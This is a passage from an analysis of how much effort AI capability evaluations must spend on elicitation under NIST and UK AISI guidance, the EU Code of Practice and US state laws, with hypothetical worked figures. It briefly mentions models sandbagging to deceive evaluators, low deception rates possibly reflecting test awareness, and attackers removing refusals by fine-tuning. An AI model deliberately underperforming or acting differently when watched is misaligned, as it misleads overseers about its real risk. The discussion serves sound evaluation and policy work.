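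METR's March 2025 list of twelve developers with frontier safety policies also includes Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and Nvidia, but no company based in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba may still have made safety commitments in an industry pledge or another document that METR does not count as a frontier safety policy. These four companies develop open-weight models, so their most important commitment would be to fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks before publishing its weights, as Meta says it will.

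## Guidance from the US and UK testing institutes

Developers decide how strict their own elicitation rules are, so a common standard would have to come from outside them. The US and UK governments have published guidance on elicitation, but no developer has to follow it. The American guidelines set goals for a capability test, while the British ones describe how to run the experiment.

### The US draft guidelines

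The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in January 2025. The document advises developers on the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. Practice 4.1 covers capability tests before release, and two of its eight recommendations concern elicitation effort.

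In recommendation 4, the institute tells evaluators to "maximize model performance on evaluation tasks" through prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means. This is a higher standard than Google DeepMind's promise to seek "appropriate" scaffolding. It also makes fine-tuning an option for every model, whereas OpenAI and Meta make it depend on the access outsiders will have. The institute suggests cheap automated tests as a first check that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Its instruction to maximize performance applies to these tests too, whereas Microsoft's elicitation rules do not cover such tests.

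Nobody can meet this standard literally, because there is always another prompt or scaffold to try. Under Recommendation 5, if a threat actor could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap" when they interpret the results.

The institute describes this gap in terms of resources, but the rule-out test requires a gap in performance, and converting one into the other is hard. An attacker with ten times the evaluators' token budget might do far better on hacking tasks but, judging by McFadyen and colleagues' results, hardly better on medical questions. Practice 4.1 includes no method for the conversion and no minimum amount of effort.

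The hypothetical model from earlier scored 30% against a threshold of 50%, with 15 points of expected later gains. Two teams that both account for the elicitation gap can reach opposite conclusions about this model. A team that adds 2 points for the gap arrives at 47% and clears the model, while a team that adds 10 points arrives at 55% and cannot clear it.

A developer could also use this wording to discount a worrying score, because evaluators with a large budget may get more out of a model than a lone amateur could. This is sometimes fair, but an amateur can download a scaffold that an expert has published, so the discount may not stay justified.

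The institute is more specific about red teams, the people who try to get around a model's safeguards. It says developers should compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team falls short, developers can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by dividing a complex task into pieces.

Dividing the task would also help in capability tests. Suppose an attack has five independent stages and the model has a 60% chance of completing each one. It would complete the whole attack about 8% of the time, and there is a 45% chance that ten full runs would all fail. Testing each stage from a fresh start would reveal the 60% success rate, which is more relevant when an attacker can step in and correct the model between stages.

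The institute also wants developers to record the time, access and other resources a red team had. For capability tests, it asks for enough detail to reproduce the evaluation, such as the prompts and inference settings, but does not list staff time or the number of setups the evaluators tried. Another team could therefore repeat the test exactly without knowing how hard the first team had looked for a better setup.

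### The margin of safety

The institute also suggests that developers consider a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate and the risk the model may pose in the real world. It does not specify a size for this margin, but recommends a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain.

The margin can cover what threat actors learn after release about misusing or augmenting the model, which corresponds to the expected later gain. But in its glossary, the institute also uses the margin to cover the additional time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have during an attack, which overlaps with recommendation 5. A developer could therefore count the elicitation gap twice, which would put the hypothetical model at 65%. Omitting the gap would be more dangerous. This could happen if the evaluators leave it to whoever sets the margin, and that person assumes the evaluators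 have already included it. The total would then be 45%, and the model would pass.

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives evaluators a starting point for estimating the gap. It distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. For each actor, the institute suggests assessing the time available and the ability to build tools around a model, fine-tune it on private data, steal its weights or get around its safeguards.

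Evaluators could turn these profiles into test conditions, for example by allowing fine-tuning when they simulate the organised group and only a public chat interface when they simulate the lone actor. They would have to choose the budgets themselves, because "some funding" could mean thousands of dollars or millions.

### METR's comments and the state of the draft

METR commented on the first draft in September 2024. In its list of publications, METR summarises the comments as suggestions for expanded guidance on capability elicitation and robust safeguards. The second draft covers both subjects, in Practice 4.1 and in the advice on red teams, but it is unclear how much of this is due to METR. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, credits more than 70 experts as a group.

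The largest additions NIST lists are three appendices, on evaluation methods, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse. The first mostly sorts tests by setting, grading method and resemblance to real misuse. This helps a team choose a test but does little to help it get a higher score from the model. Practice 4.1 has no equivalent of METR's procedure for sorting failures or of METR's final declarations.

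NIST also revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open models. It suggests offering a model through an API before publishing its weights, and warns that developers can do little to withdraw or restrict the model once the weights are public. It also advises red teams to consider every level of access, up to direct access to the model's parameters. Unlike Meta, NIST sets no stricter elicitation rule for open weights in Practice 4.1, though the practice already includes fine-tuning for all models.

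For both open and closed models, the institute is interested in marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the quality of elicitation for both the new model and the existing tools. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 40% and an older one 35%, but evaluators have spent two days on the new model while others have spent a year improving scaffolds for the old one. With the same effort, the new model may outscore the old one by much more than 5 points.

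NIST accepted comments until 15 March 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists the document as a second public draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. The institute had based the guidelines partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked five days after NIST released the draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since replaced the institute at NIST.

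### Later guidance from NIST

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft from CAISI on testing language models and agents with automatically graded tasks. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Those organisations are also the least able to elicit a model well. An automated test saves them from having to grade answers, but somebody still has to check whether a different prompt or tool would have produced better answers.

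Two other publications address related problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announces AI 800-3, which aims to make benchmark results more statistically sound. Better statistics can narrow the error around a score, but they don't correct a score that is too low because the test setup was poor. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments.

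NIST's open research questions include how well evaluations before deployment predict a model's risks and impacts afterwards. NIST does not offer evaluators a settled method for setting a margin for later gains.

### The UK protocol

AISI, the UK institute, wrote its elicitation protocol for its own researchers. Methods were often inconsistent and worked poorly when researchers applied them to another model or task, which made it hard to build on earlier results. AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising experiments across the institute and turned the good practices into a checklist.

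AISI groups elicitation practices under scientific rigour, internal knowledge sharing and "elicitation craftsmanship". For rigour, researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also prevent data leakage between development and test tasks and check whether the two sets differ in important ways.

In a hypothetical experiment on hacking tasks, researchers start with a simple scaffold and record a baseline score of 20%. A pilot run on a few tasks shows that the scaffold cuts off long error messages, so the model doesn't receive the explanation of why its commands fail. AISI's checklist covers detecting and fixing "egregious failures", and this would be one. The researchers repair the scaffold, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompt techniques that might help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The final score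 on fresh tasks is 34%.

The baseline makes the 34% score much more informative because it shows that elicitation added 14 points. A reader might reasonably suspect that a team with more time would add a few more. The case for a small elicitation gap would be stronger if the score had started at 34% and stayed there through a dozen serious attempts to improve it.

A developer's claim that few easy improvements remain depends on failed attempts, which researchers often leave out of their reports. AISI has its researchers report both negative and positive results in a consistent format, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Developers could use the same kind of records to support their claim, and the records would make it easier to check the declaration that METR requires on this point.

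AISI admits that elicitation is partly a craft. It treats the more intuitive and creative parts as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate them. This is realistic, but it means two teams could follow the checklist equally closely and get different scores because one is better at designing scaffolds.

AISI also reads the transcripts of its agents' runs to learn what its scores leave out. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an article on this work, warns that a pass rate alone does not show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would improve its performance.

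### Simulating different attackers

The US institute tells evaluators to maximise performance, which produces one score that they then have to adjust for each threat actor. The UK's AISI is interested in using elicitation to represent different actors, who vary in their skill with elicitation techniques, the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and the amount of computation they can afford.

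Evaluators could test the same model under several sets of conditions. These invented figures show why that can be more useful than a single maximum:

| Simulated actor | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Chat interface, no scaffold | 8% |
| Criminal group | Public scaffold, 5 million tokens per task | 25% |
| State hacking unit | Custom scaffold, fine-tuning, 50 million tokens per task | 45% |

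A developer worried about amateurs would look at the first row, while one worried about stolen weights would look at the last. Comparing the rows also gives evaluators some idea of how resources affect performance, as recommendation 5 of the US draft requires. The method is only as realistic as the conditions, and it is unreliable for the strongest attackers because a government institute may not know what scaffolds another state's hackers have built.

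The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our Research Agenda* that automated cyber evaluations often miss the upper limit of a model's capabilities. It therefore supplements them with "expert probing", in which specialists in cybersecurity and AI work directly with the model to look for the most it can do and the minimum human help an agent needs to complete a task. AISI found that this better simulates a sophisticated attacker.

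The amount of human help an agent needs is a useful measure because it indicates how skilled an attacker would have to be to use the agent successfully. If an agent fails a task on its own but succeeds after one hint that any competent hacker could give, competent hackers could still use it for that task. If it needs ten hints from a leading specialist, few attackers could do so.

AISI plans studies that compare less skilled people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. These would measure what amateurs get out of a model, so evaluators would not have to estimate it by subtracting from an expert team's score. AISI also wants to improve its own agents enough to find a model's upper limit without expert probing.

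### Elicitation as a forecast

AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could also help predict future capabilities at low cost. If an elaborate scaffold lets today's model complete a task, a later model might complete it with a simple prompt, so the experiment could give early warning of that capability.

AISI presents this only as a promising area of research. Even if such an experiment works, it may show which capabilities are coming but not when. Setting a safety margin requires knowing the timing, because the margin has to last until the next test.

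Evaluators also risk confusing past gains with future ones. The researchers in the hacking example raised the score from 20% to 34%, but the measured score already includes those 14 points, and they do not show that later scaffolds will add another 14. Evaluators could get better evidence by testing a model from a year ago with both the best scaffold of that time and the best scaffold now. The difference between the two scores would directly measure the gains from a year of scaffold improvements, though only for that model and set of tasks.

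### Shared practice between governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the American and British approaches into advice for independent evaluators. It draws on AI 800-2, which uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation, and it refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail on separating data.

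The network recommends dividing an evaluation's tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of about two to five tasks lets evaluators experiment by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, is for improving prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, is for the final score only.

The network calls tuning and scoring on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It can make a lucky prompt look like a better one. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on the same 24 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 47% on average by luck alone, but only around 30% on fresh tasks.

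Splitting the tasks into separate sets makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, the split might be 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. If the model solves 7 of the 24, its score is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 47%. That is very wide for comparing the score with a 50% threshold, even before allowing for the elicitation gap or later gains. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A team with thousands of short questions can easily get both good tuning and a precise score, but a team with a few dozen long hacking exercises has to give up some of one to get the other.

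Evaluators should also record every change they make, including settings they later discard, with the reason for each change and its effect. They should report the model's reasoning effort, which company's servers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. The servers matter because the same model can perform differently if a provider shortens its context or runs it at lower numerical precision. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch such problems.

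The network is less demanding than METR on refusals, which METR treats as spurious failures. The network asks evaluators to justify leaving safeguards on or off based on the test's purpose, and it knows of no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. An outside evaluator without access to a version of the model that rarely refuses may therefore be unable to tell how much of a low score comes from refusals.

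The network's advice also helps with comparisons between models, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier. Evaluators should always grade both models the same way, but they can prompt them differently if the aim is to find out what each can do.

The network's members have agreed on how to improve and record a score. They leave agent tests, human studies and the interpretation of results to other documents, although they consider much of their advice relevant to agents. They have therefore not agreed on how to adjust a score for a stronger attacker, which is a question of interpretation that Recommendation 5 of the US draft addresses.

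### When to stop

The American and British documents would work better together than alone. Practice 4.1 tells evaluators to maximise performance but gives little guidance on how to do it. Evaluators could run a sound experiment by following AISI's protocol, but they would still need the American instruction to correct the result for any advantage an attacker has.

A team could follow both sets of guidance and still not know when it had done enough. Practice 4.1 sets no stopping point short of the maximum. AISI wants researchers to exhaust the prompt techniques that could improve performance, but its account of the protocol does not specify how many hours or attempts, or how much computation, this requires. The network leaves open whether evaluations that use less computation count as good practice, and which steps a team with few resources should put first.

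The point about returns on engineering effort suggests one possible rule. Evaluators could record the score after each week of work and stop when the remaining gains would be too small to change the decision. In the hacking example, suppose the score rises from the 20% baseline to 28% after one week, 32% after two and 34% after three. Each week's gain is half the previous one. If that pattern continued forever, all future weeks together would add only 2 more points:

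**1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2**

The evaluators would then have an estimate of the elicitation gap from their own data. With 15 points added for later gains, the total is 34 + 2 + 15 = 51%, just above the 50% threshold. Without the 2 points, they would have cleared the model at 49%. In this case they should keep working or treat the model as dangerous, even though progress is now very slow.

Three weeks of data are a weak basis for such a projection, and the score may flatten only because the team has run out of ideas. On the GPU kernel benchmark, for example, a curve based on the creators' own attempts might have levelled off well before the speedup that METR later reached. The rule would therefore work best with the second team that METR recommends. That team should use different scaffolds, have no stake in the release, and try to beat the final score before anyone relies on the projection.

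## The EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The American and British guidance is voluntary, but companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU must comply with the AI Act. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Act relatively vague about how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes one way, and its Appendix 3 contains a standard for elicitation.

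### Legal standing

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as voluntary and as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

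CSET writes that signatories to the Code have a "presumption of conformity", but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to comply with the Act by other means, and CSET thinks the Code is a useful signal of how rigorous those means should be.

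The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The standard of elicitation

Signatories must meet Appendix 3 in full risk assessments, which they carry out at least before releasing a model in the EU and again after certain changes. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, for example after a set amount of additional training, and these need not meet Appendix 3. The lighter tests therefore have the same weakness as OpenAI's scalable evaluations.

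Appendix 3.1 requires rigour in three respects. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test. Evaluators can show this with large enough samples, close reading of transcripts, and repeated runs with stronger or weaker prompts. External validity means that the result is a good proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers could obtain consistent results. One way to show this is to give the elicitation techniques, data and code to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

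Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company cannot meet this standard just by testing as hard as its competitors.

The techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The Code lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjustments to computation per task, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. The words "such as" introduce the list, so a developer could argue that fine-tuning is optional, but it would then have to explain how its evaluation was still at the forefront without a technique the Code names.

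A standard tied to the state of the art rises as methods improve, so it avoids the problem that led Anthropic to drop its fixed numbers. But it is harder to audit, because developers keep their best scaffolds private and a regulator may know only the published ones. The regulator can still use published results to identify weak elicitation. For instance, after METR's work on GPU kernels, a developer that gave its model one attempt per kernel in a basic scaffold could hardly claim that its methods were state of the art.

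Appendix 3.2 also sets two minimum conditions. The first requires signatories to match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. This resembles Microsoft's rule and has the same weakness, because developers write the scenarios themselves and a company that describes only amateurs sets itself a low minimum. But the company would still have to reach the state of the art, so a narrow scenario saves it less work than it would under a rule based on the attacker alone.

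The glossary precisely describes one type of attacker, "non-state external threats", as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have major attack infrastructure. Signatories use this definition to plan how to protect a model's weights from theft. Appendix 3.2 does not refer to it.

The definition would be demanding if evaluators applied it to elicitation. A test team with one month would need 30 people to match the work of ten people over three months. At about $10 per run, the average cost in AISI's cyber tests, $1 million would pay for 100,000 runs.

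The second condition is that signatories match the expected use of the model, including its scaffolds and tools. Expected use includes products they plan or are considering. It also includes existing products that use similar models, if the signatory knows about them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. For example, a company may release a model as a plain chatbot while knowing that competitors' models already run inside coding agents that work for hours. It must then test its model in an equivalent agent unless it can exclude that use. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as preliminary, so more specific rules may follow.

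### Time, staff, computation and access

Appendix 3.4 sets out what a developer must give the people who run the evaluations.

| Resource | What signatories must provide | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the evaluations | "at least 20 business days" as an example |
| Staff | Adequate staffing, with technical skill and knowledge of the risk | None for team size |
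| Computation | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | None |
| Engineering | Enough to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower the score | None |
| Model access | Adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | None |
| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | None |

The Code's example of adequate time for evaluations is that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. This applies to the developer's own evaluation teams and also to independent external evaluators, because Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give them adequate time under Appendix 3.4 as well.

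Twenty business days is four working weeks, close to the month that METR had in mind for its example protocol. The figure is an example of adequate time, so a shorter test does not automatically breach the Code, but the developer would need to show why less time was enough for that risk and method. A new method or a difficult risk may need more than 20 days.

The text is also unclear about what has to fit into the period. A team testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons might have 20 days for each or 20 days in total. If it spends the first ten days building and debugging its tasks, it has only ten left to run them and study the results. Samwald and colleagues also do not specify that the team must have the final version of the model for the whole period, and a new version that arrives late could make the early results less relevant.

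The engineering clause matches METR's treatment of spurious failures, including its view that a refusal can hide a capability. Access may extend to the model's written reasoning and its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. These could help evaluators notice deliberate underperformance, which a final score would not show.

The appendix lists as indications of expertise a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years of relevant work. These are weak evidence of skill in elicitation. A virologist with a PhD may never have built a scaffold, which is presumably why the team as a whole must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk.

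### What the developer has to report

Before release, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. It must describe how they elicited the model, what access and resources the internal and external evaluators had, and how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. Meta's framework contains a similar but voluntary promise.

The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could easily miss a flaw in the test setup. If a bug spoiled 10% of runs, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five came from a spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, and it would need to do so to check how good the elicitation was.

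Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny of developers' practices.

### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory may proceed only if the model's risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, the signatory defines tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then applies its acceptance criteria with a safety margin.

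The margin must account for "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and capability improvements after the assessment. These correspond to the elicitation gap and the expected later gain in the rule-out test. Developers must also allow for safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. Measure 4.1 avoids the overlap in the US draft guidelines by listing under-elicitation separately from later improvements.

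Signatories choose the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". They must describe the margin in the Model Report they give the AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. A developer that used no margin for under-elicitation would therefore have to defend that choice to a regulator.

Samwald and colleagues suggest one useful source of evidence, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. In a hypothetical case, a developer looks back at four earlier models and finds that, within six months of release, outsiders beat its own test scores by 6, 9, 14 and 19 points. These differences include both the elicitation gap and later gains. The average is 12 and the worst is 19. For a new model that scores 34% against a threshold of 50%, the two choices lead to opposite decisions:

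| Margin | Calculation | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Average past error | 34 + 12 = 46 | Yes |
| Worst past error | 34 + 19 = 53 | No |

The average would have been too small for two of the four earlier models, so it is a poor choice for a severe risk. Four models are also very little data, but even a short record like this would be better evidence than an evaluator's guess. None of the developers' frameworks requires such a record.

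The margin has to last until the developer assesses the model again. Signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with the exemptions that OpenAI repeats in its own framework, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. Examples include new tools, more inference compute and better evaluation methods. A scaffold built outside the company could therefore trigger a new assessment once the developer notices it, even though the weights have not changed.

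Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories generally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can keep trying new scaffolds long after the developer's own team has moved to other work.

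### Independent external evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to their own staff. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate information security. They must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This requirement is much stronger than Anthropic's review process, in which the reviewers do not have to run the model.

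There are two exemptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer model", which the developer compares with a safe reference model. The reference must either have completed the full assessment process or have been on the market before the Code came out, and the developer needs detailed knowledge of it. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets these conditions:

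- The developer foresees no materially different risk scenario for it.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

The exemption saves work when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it relies on benchmarks that can miss differences between the two. Suppose the old and new models both score 40% on a quick test in a simple scaffold, but a better scaffold would raise the old one to 45% and the new one to 60%. The quick test would make them look equally safe. The developer has to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors, but it might not suspect an error of 15 points unless it had already tried the better scaffold.

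If the reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessment it skipped.

The second exemption is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. This recruitment period is separate from the 20 days for testing. If the search fails, the developer may go ahead without an external evaluation, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a larger safety margin.

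This exemption is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but it could become a loophole if developers offer terms that good evaluators refuse. The developer must justify its use of either exemption in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least ask about the terms. In June 2026, the office was still developing its requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence, and it invited experts to a workshop on them (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

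### Models with published weights

These rules apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), citing the Commission's guidance, reports that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

Appendix 3 applies the same elicitation standard to open-weight models as to other models. But the requirement to match misuse actors affects open-weight models more, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model and remove its refusals. A developer would find it hard to claim that it had matched these actors unless it had also fine-tuned the model. Meta's framework explicitly includes this step.

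Safeguards have to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The Code suggests, for example, keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are public. A closed model is also exempt from that duty if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Under-elicitation could make this exemption easier to claim by lowering the developer's score for its own model.

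### Enforcement and official guidance so far

The Commission's first step was to send companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

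One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission sent these questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidelines on how to carry out an external evaluation. Arab 48 also mentions guidance on how much time evaluations need. Such guidance could make the 20-day example more precise, but it is unclear whether the guidelines specify any level of elicitation effort.

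The Commission can also test models itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. This access can exceed that of the developer's own employees, and the developer may not impose limits that materially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds and have the developer switch off logging of its tests. With the weights, its experts could fine-tune a model and try their own scaffolds, which would be the most direct check on a developer's claim that little capability remains to be found.

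The Commission needs staff and equipment to use these powers well. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. In 2025, the safety chapter's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, mainly about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, politicians and researchers ask the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories object that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. The Commission does not appear to have fined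 any developer for poor elicitation.

### Three American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to do so. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law sets no standard for scaffolds, fine-tuning, computation or testing time.

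New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and also lets developers decide how much elicitation to do. Illinois's SB 315 would set a stricter elicitation standard than these two laws only if it regulated the testing itself, as well as requiring developers to publish and follow a framework.

| Rules | Elicitation standard | Safety margin | External evaluation |
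|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | State of the art, matching misuse actors and expected use | Required, with no set size | Required, with two exemptions |
| California, SB 53 | None beyond the developer's framework | None beyond the developer's framework | Disclosure only |
| New York, RAISE Act | None beyond the developer's framework | None beyond the developer's framework | Disclosure only |
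| Illinois, SB 315 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

A law that holds companies to their own frameworks is stricter for those that make precise promises. For example, California's attorney general could use Meta's records to check whether it followed its rule on token budgets for agents. Anthropic's promise of "significant effort" would be much harder to enforce. Such a law gives developers a reason to keep their elicitation rules vague, whereas under the EU Code a vague framework does not lower the standard their tests must meet.

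## Whether short pre-deployment tests can meet the requirements

The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation, and METR had about a month in mind for its own procedure. Outside evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

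In 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was giving its testers only days. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected more elicitation effort to raise the scores. OpenAI denied compromising safety. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

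METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a longer assessment, but METR had to cover Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in four weeks (20 working days). It was also studying the risk from misaligned agents inside these companies, not misuse by outsiders.

Two other tests from 2026 show more clearly what evaluators can learn before a release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a simulated attack on a company network, and METR (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table lists these and some other tests, with a dash for each missing detail.

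| Evaluator and model | Length of access | Kind of access | Elicitation | Limits the evaluator stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Relatively short | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Less than METR thought worthwhile | More effort would probably raise scores |
| Apollo Research and AISI: Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | A week or less | Before release | – | Apollo: low deception rates may reflect awareness of the test |
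| CAISI and AISI: safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | – | Several versions of the safeguards, with technical details | Searches for ways around the safeguards | – |
| METR: internal models at four companies, 2026 | Four weeks | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | – | – |
| AISI: Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not stated | Two successive checkpoints | Ten runs of up to 100 million tokens | No active defenders; scores still rising at the token limit |
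| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Not stated | API access to two versions, with raw reasoning | Standard agent loop on METR's own tasks | No robust measurement |

AISI and METR should have stated how long they had access in the last two cases, because readers need this to judge how close a score is to the best the model could achieve.

### Levels of access

Developers can also restrict what evaluators may do with the model and what they may know about it. Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine these restrictions with the time evaluators are given, which they believe correspond to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative".

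| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and read outputs, including the model's reasoning and versions that rarely refuse | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Grey-box: they can also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each token | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | White-box: they can also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

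Even the lowest level includes 20 business days, so the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well short. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more time than that. They worked from public documents, so some private arrangements may have allowed more time.

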